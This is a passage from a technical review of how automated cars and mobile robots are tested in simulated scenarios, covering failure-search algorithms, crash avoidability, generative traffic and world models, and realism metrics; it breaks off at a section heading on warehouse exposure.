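Myers and Saigol sensibly propose that a single collision should fail the car if everyone else behaves reasonably. If somebody else behaves unreasonably, the result counts towards an average, because no car can avoid every such crash. The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. In the earlier cut-in at 120 km/h, with a closing speed of 36 km/h, the other driver is clearly at fault if the gap is 5 m, but not if it is 20 m. At 12 m, the automated car can just avoid a collision by braking almost as hard as a dry road allows. Whether a crash at that distance fails the car outright or only counts towards the average depends on how the regulator defines reasonable behaviour.

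## Searching for failures by computer, since 2017

To repair a car, engineers need examples of failure, not the representative sample of tests they would need to estimate how often it will crash. A computer can search for failures by using the result of each simulation to choose the next one. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, found 86 papers on such methods from 2017 to 2020.

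A search has four parts. A logical scenario supplies the parameters and their ranges, a simulator runs each test, a score measures how dangerous the test was, and a rule picks the next test from the scores so far. The score is necessary because most tests end without a crash, and a "pass" alone does not help the computer decide where to look next. If the score shows that the car stopped with 1 m to spare, a slightly shorter gap is worth trying.

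### Two danger scores

Time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, shows how soon two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speeds. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the braking needed to prevent the collision. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, list both among the usual measures. For a gap *g* and a closing speed *v*, with the car in front holding its speed,

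DRAC = *v*² / (2*g*).

In a cut-in with a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 1.5 seconds and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is 3.3 m/s². Software usually scores a whole test by its worst value, such as the lowest TTC.

Neither score allows for the time the ego vehicle takes to react. Suppose it needs half a second and can then brake at 6 m/s². It uses up 5 m of the gap before it starts to brake and another 10² / (2 × 6), or 8.3 m, while it slows to the other car's speed. It therefore needs about 13.3 m, so it can avoid a crash if the gap is 15 m. If the gap is 12 m, it will hit the other car at about 4 m/s, however good its software is.

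| Gap | Closing speed | TTC | DRAC | Gap needed | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 13.3 m | Avoidable |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 4.2 m/s² | 13.3 m | Unavoidable |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 43.3 m | Unavoidable |

The first and last rows have the same TTC, although the car can avoid only one of the crashes. DRAC differs between those two rows, but in the middle row it is well below the car's braking limit and the crash is still unavoidable. The scores can guide a search, but engineers need a separate calculation to judge whether the car could have avoided the crashes it finds. That calculation depends on its assumptions, since a road with enough grip for braking at 7.2 m/s² would make the crash at the 12 m gap just avoidable.

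### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary or genetic algorithm keeps a small population of scenarios and breeds new ones from the most dangerous. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, used one to test Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, in a cut-in with four parameters: the ego vehicle's speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, the duration of the lane change and the difference in speed. The search goes as follows:

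1. Spread 15 scenarios across the parameter ranges and simulate them.
2. Choose pairs of parents, favouring those with dangerous scores.
3. Mix each pair's parameter values and change some of them slightly.
4. Simulate the new scenarios and keep the most dangerous for the next round.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose one parent scenario has a gap of 20 m closing at 12 m/s and the other has a gap of 14 m closing at 6 m/s. Their TTCs are 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. A child that inherits the shorter gap and the higher closing speed has a TTC of 1.2 seconds, so it is more dangerous than either parent. Combining parents works here because the danger rises steadily as the gap shrinks or the closing speed increases. It works less well for a fault such as the unrecognised boat on a trailer, because the score doesn't change gradually as the trailer looks more or less like a boat.

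In two and a half hours, the search ran an average of 320 cut-ins in a detailed simulator and found 129 failures. Sorokin and colleagues counted a time to collision below half a second as a failure, so not all of these were crashes.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) applied evolutionary search to the planning software of Baidu Apollo, a much larger open-source system. They first read its code to find the 80 ways it can switch between driving situations, for example from following a lane to dealing with a stop sign. They combined 30 of these with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle, and the search varied that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. The score combined the distance to the other vehicle with how far the ego vehicle strayed from the centre and direction of its lane.

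Kim and colleagues found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour in 20,635 tests and traced them by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed to complete a task, such as pulling over in an emergency. One car stopped permanently at a stop sign because it had replanned its route just after its nose crossed the line. The software then no longer treated the situation as a stop sign, so it never removed the imaginary wall it had placed there to make the car stop.

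One useful failure was a collision with a stationary vehicle that the car reliably detected only from about 20 m away. The car could have stopped in about 6.5 m at its braking limit of 6 m/s², but the software that smooths its path for comfort did not allow full braking. Kim and colleagues patched four of the other causes, and those failures disappeared.

SafePlanner and three simpler versions each ran for nine hours. The full method found 10 distinct faults, while random testing found 4. Removing either the scenarios based on the code or the genetic search from the full method reduced the number to 7.

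### Starting from real crashes

A search can also start from real crashes. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) reconstructed 143 Chinese crashes between two passenger cars from video and used them to define a logical scenario in which the ego vehicle approaches a slowing car from behind. The scenario's four parameters are the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and how hard the car in front brakes. Their ranges come from the crashes, and dividing these ranges into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios.

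Zhou's search is a form of simulated annealing, which moves from one scenario to another instead of breeding a population. It changes one parameter by a random amount, then tests a nearby scenario it has not tried. If the new scenario is more dangerous, the search continues from there. If its lowest TTC is higher by Δ, the search still moves there with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that gradually falls. For a rise of half a second, the probability is 61% at *T* = 1 and 0.7% at *T* = 0.1. The search can therefore leave a cluster of crashes early on and look elsewhere.

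With Apollo driving the ego vehicle, 23.0% of the annealing search's tests ended in a crash, compared with 13.5% for a genetic algorithm and 4.4% for random testing. Zhou also reports 96.8% "coverage" of crashes, but defines this as a share of the crashes found by at least one of the four methods compared, so crashes that all four missed are not counted. The stated budget was 11,000 tests per method, but the published percentages are consistent only if the annealing search ran about 8,000. In that case, it was more efficient than the comparison suggests.

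### Surrogate models

Even a good search spends most of its time running simulations. A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation that predicts a test's danger score from its parameters. Engineers simulate a few hundred scenarios and fit the surrogate to the results. The search then evaluates new scenarios on the surrogate first.

In the version that Sorokin and colleagues used for comparison, the computer runs the simulator only when the surrogate's prediction is too uncertain to tell a pass from a failure. Suppose a TTC below 0.5 seconds is a failure and the surrogate is typically wrong by 0.2 seconds. If it predicts 0.9 seconds, the computer counts the test as a pass. If it predicts 0.6 seconds, the true value could be above or below 0.5, so the computer runs the simulation.

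The results were mixed. When a pedestrian crossed ahead of the car, the search found an average of 164 failures with a surrogate and 76 without one. In the cut-in scenario, the search with a surrogate covered 825 scenarios instead of 320 but found 88 failures instead of 129. A surrogate must approximate the whole loop of perception, planning and control, and a small change in a parameter can make a car switch from braking to changing lanes. A smooth approximation is also likely to miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of gaps, such as the radar reflection failure described earlier.

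Sorokin and colleagues' own method, SimFusion, has the easier task of predicting whether a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one would give the same pass-or-fail result. It uses the fast one only if agreement is likely. SimFusion found 177 failures in the cut-in scenario and 247 in the pedestrian scenario, more than either alternative. However, the fast simulator sometimes passes a scenario that the detailed one would fail. When the researchers reran a sample of the pedestrian tests it had passed, 20% failed in the detailed simulator.

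### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described above mostly fix the scenario before the simulation starts. Adaptive stress testing instead disturbs the vehicle's surroundings at every time step to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

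In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, a learning program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings are. The simulator moves everything forward and reports whether the car has hit the pedestrian. The program then receives a reward:

- 0 if there is a crash;
- −ln(1 + *M*) for each step without one, where *M* measures how unusual the chosen disturbance was, in standard deviations;
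- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without a crash.

The last penalty is so large that the program first learns to cause any crash. The smaller penalties then lead it towards crashes that need events that are less unusual.

Koren and colleagues call *M* a proxy for probability, but the approximation can be poor. Two disturbances of one standard deviation get a total penalty of 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, the same as a single disturbance of three standard deviations. If disturbances follow a bell curve, the two small ones are about 33 times as likely as the single large one. Which failure is most likely also depends on the pedestrian model, in which the pedestrian on average walks straight on, whatever the car does.

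The program found several kinds of crash. Many happened because the researchers' simple driving model did not respond to anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, a weakness they already knew about. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can find an obvious fault. Early versions also needed a new training run for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) aimed to remove this requirement in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

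Lee's differential version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to compare each software update with the previous version, without repeating every test.

### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

If a search is rewarded for crashes, the easiest solution is often to make another car swerve into the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues collected figures on how often other vehicles were to blame for the crashes a search found. They were to blame for 151 of the 192 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer, an evolutionary search tool from 2020, and for all 1,109 found by a method that gave the surrounding cars random starting positions and constant speeds. The share was lower for another tool, DriveFuzz, at 10 out of 31.

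Crashes that no software could have prevented don't help engineers fix the ego vehicle's software. They also distort comparisons, because a car can look worse just from being tested in more impossible situations. Zhou's crash-derived scenarios have this weakness. In the hardest of them, the ego vehicle travels at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car moving at 5.5 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it would need a gap of about 15.6 m to avoid a crash, even if the car in front slowed no further. Zhou describes no check for avoidability, so some of the crashes may not have been Apollo's fault.

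Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward so that a crash counts only if the car behaved improperly first. They judged this by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and responding when the distance becomes unsafe. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash, and in one example a pedestrian walked into its side. Under the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in more than a quarter of the time steps in most crashes. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

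Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, judge the other driver instead. They discard a crash if the other car was closer than a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. With both cars able to brake at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, they set the safe distance at

(*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 10 + 0.2 *v*₁ + 5 metres,

where *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ that of the car in front, in m/s. For an ego vehicle at 120 km/h and another car at 84 km/h, which gives the closing speed of 10 m/s used above, this comes to about 68 m. The rule is so strict because it allows for the car in front braking to a standstill.

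Under this rule, a crash after a 15 m cut-in would not count, even though the ego vehicle could have prevented it by braking at 6 m/s². A filter based on whether the other driver behaved badly, rather than on whether the ego vehicle could have coped, can discard real faults. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated car should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that anything worse lies outside its operational design domain. They concede that the boundary is vague, since nobody has a method for defining such a domain completely. Filtering by avoidability seems better for engineers looking for faults, while blame matters more to a regulator deciding whether a car should fail.

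Li and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by testing only situations in which the ego vehicle must give way, so the other cars can be dangerous while obeying every traffic rule. They calculate the hardest case that the ego vehicle can still handle. For example, if the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to reach the point where its path crosses that of a car approaching at 15 m/s, it can go first only if that car is at least 45 m from the point, and otherwise it should wait.

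All eight open-source driving systems tested sometimes went when they should have waited. The worst result was for Transfuser, an end-to-end system, which did so in 71.5% of tests at junctions with yield signs. More troubling, five of the eight, including all four end-to-end systems, sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier one. In the kinds of situation where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of tests.

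These results suggest that a car can survive the worst avoidable cut-in and still crash in a milder one, which weakens a common argument for searching at the extremes. In one test, the driving software supplied with the Carla simulator accelerated safely across a junction. When the researchers restarted it from a position and speed it had passed through on that run, it accelerated more gently and hit an approaching car.

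### Repeated failures, simulator errors and missing rates

Once a search has found one crash, the most dangerous scenarios nearby are usually slight variations of it. Li and colleagues report that 52 crashes found by the tool DoppelTest came from only 4 distinct cases, because the others differed only in vehicles that didn't affect what the car should do. Sorokin and colleagues grouped their failures by features such as speed and distance at the closest moment. In the pedestrian tests, the search with a surrogate found more than twice as many failures as the search without one, but covered only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the search without one. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to compare search methods, although many papers do it.

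One remedy, used by Corso and colleagues, is to give the learning program a bonus for crashes in which the vehicles and pedestrians follow different paths from those in earlier crashes. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) restarts its search at random points, also to find more varied crashes. Humeniuk and colleagues instead group similar failures after the search. They describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and group the sequences that need the fewest changes to turn one into another. This reduced about 200 failures per system to about 12 patterns, few enough for engineers to watch on video. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator with one other car, and real traffic would probably produce more patterns.

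A collision that the vehicle could have avoided may still be too unrealistic to teach engineers much, for example if a pedestrian zigzags across the road. To keep scenarios realistic, adaptive stress testing penalises unusual behaviour, and SafePlanner limits the other vehicle to manoeuvres based on ISO 34502. Researchers have also trained scenario generators on recorded traffic so that simulated road users behave more like real ones.

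Some failures are caused by the simulator rather than the car. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, mostly because the car passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. In the cut-in scenario, six searches in the simple simulator ran more than 3,600 tests and found no failures that recurred in the detailed simulator. For all the methods they compared, Sorokin and colleagues repeated every failure in a second, better simulator. This is a sensible precaution that removes false failures, but it cannot recover real failures that the first simulator missed.

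The results also depend on each team's choice of simulator, driving system and definition of failure. *Drivora* (2026) offers shared software for running different search methods on 12 driving systems, which should allow fairer comparisons.

A search does not produce a failure rate, which is its most basic limitation. In Zhou's tests, the same version of Apollo crashed five times as often under the annealing search as under random testing, and neither figure indicates how often it would crash on the road. To get a rate, engineers have to weight the failures by exposure. A lack of new failures is also poor evidence that none remain. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, random testing found nothing new after the first three hours, by which time it had found only 4 of the 10 faults that the full method found.

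## Scenarios generated by learned models, since 2022

A search varies a few parameters chosen by an engineer. Generative models are neural networks that learn from many examples and produce new ones. They can supply much that those parameters leave out, such as how a driver drifts and hesitates before cutting in, or how the cut-in appears on camera. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found a clear rise in publications on the subject. Traffic models generate the movements of road users, language models write scenarios as text or code, and world models produce sensor data.

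### Traffic models steered towards danger

A traffic model predicts how every vehicle in a scene will move over the next few seconds, given the map and the vehicles' recent movements. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, used one to create dangerous scenarios. Their method, STRIVE, compresses each vehicle's future path into a short list of numbers, called a latent code. The model also learns how common different codes are in recorded traffic. To generate a scenario, the software goes through these steps:

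1. Take eight seconds of recorded traffic, keep the first two seconds fixed, and find the codes that reproduce the other six.
2. Adjust the surrounding vehicles' codes slightly to bring one of them closer to the ego vehicle, with a penalty for codes that are unlikely under the traffic model.
3. Run the ego vehicle's planning software in the changed scene, since its reaction affects where a collision could happen.
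4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. If there is a collision, look for a path that would have avoided it, and discard the scenario if there is none.

Rempe and colleagues tested STRIVE on a simple planner that could not change lanes. The planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before alteration, and STRIVE found an escape path for 86.8% of the collisions. They also compared STRIVE with a method that adjusts one car's acceleration directly, without a traffic model. In that test, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. The attacking car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the simpler method, and 83.5% of STRIVE's collisions were avoidable, compared with 73.4% of the simpler method's.

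The recordings contained no collisions, so a strong penalty in step 2 made collisions hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the ego vehicle. As a result, the traffic model does less to keep the driving of the vehicle that causes the crash realistic than it does for the other vehicles, although that vehicle still has to obey the laws of motion.

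Much later work uses diffusion models. In training, researchers add random noise to recorded paths, and the network learns to remove it. To generate traffic, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in stages until plausible paths remain. Testers can steer this process without retraining the network by using guidance. They define an "energy", a quantity that is low for the behaviour they want, and the software shifts the chosen vehicle's path towards lower energy as the noise is removed.

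Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, give the general formula for the result:

*p*(*x*) ∝ *q*(*x*) e^(−*βE*(*x*))

Here *q*(*x*) is the learned density of a set of paths, *E*(*x*) is their energy, and *β* sets the strength of the guidance. For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the other car and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. Suppose a hard cut-in is 1,000 times rarer than a gentle lane change in the learned traffic. If their energies are 1 and 5 and *β* is 2, guidance raises the relative probability of the hard cut-in by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, making it about three times as common as the gentle lane change. In practice, the software can only approximate the correct shift while the paths are still noisy.

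Pal and colleagues hand-picked 25 scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,500 hours of human driving. In each scene, they used guidance to make one car both brake and cut in, while the other vehicles followed a standard driving model. They compared two planners, an existing one and their own, with and without the attacking car.

| Measure | Existing planner | With attack | New planner | With attack |
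|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (out of 100) | 80.5 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 54.0 |
| Collisions that were the planner's fault | 4% | 23% | 4% | 26% |

The new planner did better in ordinary traffic, but its performance fell more under attack. With only 25 scenes, each scene accounts for 4 percentage points, so the difference between 23% and 26% means little. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that picking scenes by hand may have introduced bias. The more useful finding is that both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the other car, which gives the developers a specific problem to work on.

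### From a sentence to a simulation

A language model can propose situations that are missing from a set of recordings. Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, wanted to turn such proposals into programs in Scenic, the scenario language described earlier. Language models asked for a complete program often wrote code that did not run, probably because they had seen few examples of Scenic. ChatScene therefore assembles each program from tested parts:

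1. The language model describes a dangerous situation, for example a car that brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches.
2. It splits the description into the other car's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions.
3. Software finds the closest match for each part in a library of Scenic fragments, which GPT-4 helped to write and people corrected.
4. The software joins the fragments and runs the program in the Carla simulator, drawing speeds and distances from ranges set in the code.
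5. After every ten runs, it narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the values that led to collisions.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ego vehicles in eight types of traffic situation. The vehicles collided in 83.1% of ChatScene's scenarios and in 67.6% of those from the best of four earlier methods. These rates depend heavily on selection, because for each route and description ChatScene kept only 2 of 50 simulations, choosing ones in which a stand-in vehicle had crashed. The ego vehicles were also very simple, with only four inputs, one of which indicated whether a vehicle was ahead. The experiment is a fair test of how well ChatScene finds crashes, but it gives little idea of how a commercial automated car would perform.

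Language models can also generate scenarios from a hazard analysis. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses one to turn hazard descriptions into code for the Carla simulator. Across 200 scenarios, 94.2% of the code had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% included every required element. The mismatches are more dangerous than the syntax errors because engineers notice when a program fails to run, but if it runs the wrong scenario, they may record that the car handled a hazard it never met.

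### One crash report, step by step

Crash reports tie generated scenarios to events that really happened. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SG-CADVLM*, converted 109 American crash reports with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Suppose one report describes a car that enters a junction from the west at high speed, on a road with two lanes, and hits a van turning left across its path. A diagram shows the junction. (The crash is invented, but the steps are those of SG-CADVLM.)

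The software first combines the text and the diagram with instructions and examples for the file formats. The model then writes a description of the roads, which the software converts to OpenDRIVE, a standard format for road networks. The first errors can arise in the model's description. If roads of this kind usually have three lanes in its training data, the model may write "three" even if the report gives a different number.

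To reduce such errors, the software calculates the model's score for each possible next word twice, with and without the report, and combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + *α*) × score with the report − *α* × score without it.

Zhao and colleagues set *α* to 0.7. Suppose the only candidates are "two" and "three". Without the report, the model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. With the report, it gives each 50%. The adjustment strengthens the report's effect, raising the probability of "two" from 50% to 73%.

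Next, the model writes the vehicles' movements as an OpenSCENARIO file and must replace "high speed" with a number. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 32 m from 70 km/h, so the model's choice may determine whether the crash is avoidable. Timing also matters, because the vehicles may never come close if the van turns two seconds early. Finally, Carla runs the files, provided they contain no invalid commands.

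Zhao and colleagues compared their system with Omnitester, an earlier framework, using the same language model for both.

| Measure | SG-CADVLM | Omnitester |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the number of junctions | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in the number of lanes | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| Scenarios rated critical or high-risk | 88.1% | 31.2% |

The first two rows measure accuracy, which clearly improved, although lane errors remain common. The last row measures danger by awarding points for collisions, near misses and short times to collision, so a scenario in which the van rams the car from behind could score as highly as the crash in the report. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain in this row to OpenSCENARIO, which allows closer control of vehicles than Omnitester's format.

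Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on reports with missing or contradictory information. With full information, 79.8% of attempts produced files that ran without manual correction. Removing speeds and other numbers reduced this to 66.1%, and introducing contradictions between text and diagram reduced it to 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues see the failures as a safeguard, since producing no scenario is better than producing an unfounded one. By that standard, the 66.1% is the most worrying result, because those files ran even though the model had to invent numbers for them.

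Even a perfect file may not recreate the crash, because an automated system driving one of the cars may approach more slowly and reach the junction after the van has gone. Engineers can make the van wait for the car, but they are then testing a variation on the crash.

### World models

STRIVE and similar methods assume that the vehicle's perception is perfect. World models remove this assumption by generating what the sensors would record next, given the recent past and the vehicle's own actions. NVIDIA published one for driving, OmniDreams, in 2026. In closed-loop testing, an ordinary simulator calculates the vehicle's new position after each driving command and passes a simplified description of the scene to OmniDreams. OmniDreams combines this description with recent images and a text instruction, such as a request for snow, to generate the next few frames for the driving software.

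OmniDreams produces only camera images in this loop. To test it, NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, both in OmniDreams and in NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The four systems ranked in the same order in both. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because three of the systems were the same software with four, two and one cameras, and most engineers would have guessed their order. The test also compared OmniDreams with another simulator, not with results from the road.

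NVIDIA also ran standard perception software on generated images from 1,000 clips to see whether it could find the vehicles and lane markings that were supposed to be there. For safety testing, this is a better check than whether the images look real to a person, because a convincing image can still lack a faint lane marking that the car's decision depends on.

Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates camera and lidar (laser scanner) data. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this broad training lets the model simulate situations its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also change the weather, rearrange the traffic or replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead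 instead of yielding.

The British company Wayve has released two such models since the start of 2025. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that lets users control the car's speed, the country, the weather, the road layout, and the position and size of other road users. GAIA-3, its successor, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, according to EVMagz. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve intends GAIA-3 for evaluating driving software as well as producing video.

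| Model | Stated uses in testing | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Rare events, changed weather and traffic, replaying drives with other decisions | None in the announcement |
| Wayve's GAIA-3 | Dangerous variations of real drives, the same test on different vehicles, changed appearance | Five times fewer synthetic tests rejected; a statement that results "closely" match the road |
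| NVIDIA's OmniDreams | Comparing driving systems, extreme weather, unusual behaviour | Same ranking of four systems as in another simulator |

Only Wayve claims that its simulation matches real driving, and it gives no figure for how closely. World models are most attractive for rare events, but these are also the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a generated rainy street with thousands of real ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of an elephant. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Safety researchers at the University of York similarly hold that assurance requires analysis, testing, monitoring and a structured argument in addition to building the model.

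### How researchers measure realism

For the movements of traffic, researchers mostly use these measures:

- the share of time that vehicles spend off the road;
- the average distance between a vehicle's generated path and its recorded one;
- the difference between generated and recorded distributions of acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes);
- the likelihood of the movements under a learned traffic model.

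The earth mover's distance is a common way to compare two distributions. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it would move. If 10% of generated accelerations are 5 m/s² where the recorded ones are 1 m/s², and the rest match, the distance is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 m/s².

All of these except the first measure how closely the generated traffic resembles recorded traffic, which is nearly always safe. A driver who brakes violently for no reason therefore counts as unrealistic, although such drivers exist. The scores cannot distinguish rare human behaviour from behaviour that no human would produce, which is the main reason more dangerous scenarios tend to score as less realistic.

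*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this conflict in a comparison of its own method with five others on 100 recorded scenes. Its method generates movements in a single step and then adjusts them towards danger. The diffusion models in the comparison need 100 steps. The danger score in this table is based on the share of scenes with a collision, and the realism score combines the first three measures above. Each score runs from 0, for the worst result among the methods compared, to 1, for the best.

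| Method | Danger, 2 vehicles steered | Realism, 2 steered | Danger, 10 steered | Realism, 10 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| CCDiff (diffusion) | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| RiskFlow | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

STRIVE causes the most collisions and produces the least realistic traffic, whether 2 or 10 vehicles are steered. Every method produces less realistic traffic when more vehicles are steered. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) used traffic recorded by Waymo and also found that guidance involves trade-offs among realism, safety and control.

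The danger scores are less impressive than they look. Based on the published figures, a score of 0 appears to correspond to collisions in 34% of scenes and a score of 1 to collisions in 56%. RiskFlow's traffic model produced collisions in 44% to 51% of scenes without any guidance, and steering it towards danger while keeping vehicles on the road reduced the rate in every setting. Many of the collisions therefore probably result from errors in the traffic model, so a high collision rate is poor evidence that a generator produces realistic dangers.

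RiskFlow, ChatScene and SG-CADVLM all report an "average displacement error", but they define it differently and disagree on whether a high value is good. In RiskFlow, it is the distance from the recorded path, and a high value means poor realism. In ChatScene, it is the distance between generated scenarios, and a high value means more variety, which is desirable. In SG-CADVLM, it is the error in software's predictions of the vehicles' paths, and Zhao and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of a valuable test.

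### Likelihood and frequency

Even if a generator trained on real traffic assigns a likelihood to each scenario, engineers cannot use it as the scenario's frequency on the road to calculate the failure rates that a search cannot provide. Rempe and colleagues measured the attacking car's average negative log-likelihood under their traffic model, which was 323 for STRIVE and 963 for the method without a traffic model. Taken literally, the difference would make the second method's attacks more than 10²⁷⁷ times less likely. The scores can reasonably rank the two methods, but a ratio that large is not a believable difference in frequency.

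One reason is that the models have almost no data where accuracy matters most. RiskFlow's traffic model was trained on nuScenes, the same source of recordings in which Rempe and colleagues found no collisions, and still produced a collision in nearly half of its scenes. Another reason is that the likelihood applies to what happens after a given starting scene. To get a rate per hour, engineers must also measure how often cars get into that starting scene in representative traffic.

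With guided diffusion, importance weights could in principle partly correct for this. Guidance multiplies the density by e^(−*βE*), so engineers would weight each result by e^(*βE*) to undo it. In the earlier example, each hard cut-in would count about 1/3,000 as much as each gentle lane change. The weights would recover only the frequencies in the *learned* traffic, with any errors they contain, and the result would be inexact because the guidance itself is approximate. Engineers cannot correct STRIVE's results this way, because it searches for a collision instead of drawing samples from a known density.

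Language models' probabilities are even less closely tied to how often events happen. The probability of a sentence depends on how people write, and people write far more about spectacular crashes than about minor ones. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes LLMScenario, a system that gives GPT-4 example scenarios rated for realism and rarity. Such ratings may lead to more useful tests, but they don't measure how often the scenarios occur.

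Advocates can reply that generators, like searches, are useful for finding faults even without data on how often scenarios occur. Learned traffic also seems to improve on earlier methods, as STRIVE's gentler accelerations suggest.

Engineers can also take a scenario's frequency from crash statistics. In an article on GAIA-2, Autonomous Vehicle International cites one crash per 535,000 miles in the United States and says that 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, which works out to one tree crash per 836 million miles. A world model can generate a video of one on demand. But the rate covers all crashes into trees, while the video shows one particular car, bend and tree, so engineers would still need to know what share of real tree crashes resembles it.

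Developers need to know how often generated scenarios occur in practice when they decide on repairs, as well as when they make safety claims. Training on generated scenarios can improve a driving system's performance on similar tests. After Zhang and colleagues retrained one of their ego vehicles on ChatScene's scenarios, its collision rate in a mixed set of new tests fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on scenarios from the best earlier method. But when Rempe and colleagues adjusted their planner's settings to suit both ordinary and generated scenes, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in generated scenes and rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones.

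On those figures, the new settings reduce total collisions only if more than about 7.5% of all scenes are as dangerous as the generated ones. The true share is surely much lower, so the adjusted planner would crash more often overall. Rempe and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a second group of settings that the planner used only when a classifier detected danger. The collision rate then fell to 54.3% in the generated scenes and stayed at 4.6% in ordinary ones.

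## Scenario testing of mobile robots, since 2016

Scenario frequencies are even harder to obtain for mobile robots than for cars. Road traffic has common lane layouts, signs and priority rules, so a cut-in in Germany is much the same event as one in Michigan. No such rules determine whether a human picker or a warehouse robot goes first at the end of an aisle. Robot makers also have nothing like national crash statistics or public traffic recordings.

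Robots and their sites also differ far more than cars and roads do. Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley point out in *GzScenic* (2021) that a simulator for a farm robot needs plants and tractors, while one for a warehouse robot needs shelves, boxes and rooms. Developers who use the same driving simulator can all reuse one pedestrian model. Carmakers can also buy specialised simulators, whereas most robot makers build their own on general-purpose platforms such as Gazebo, usually with much less money.

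*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and describes the field as fragmented and often ad hoc. Of the 59 papers it classes as mainly about the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 real-world tests.

### Exposure in one warehouse

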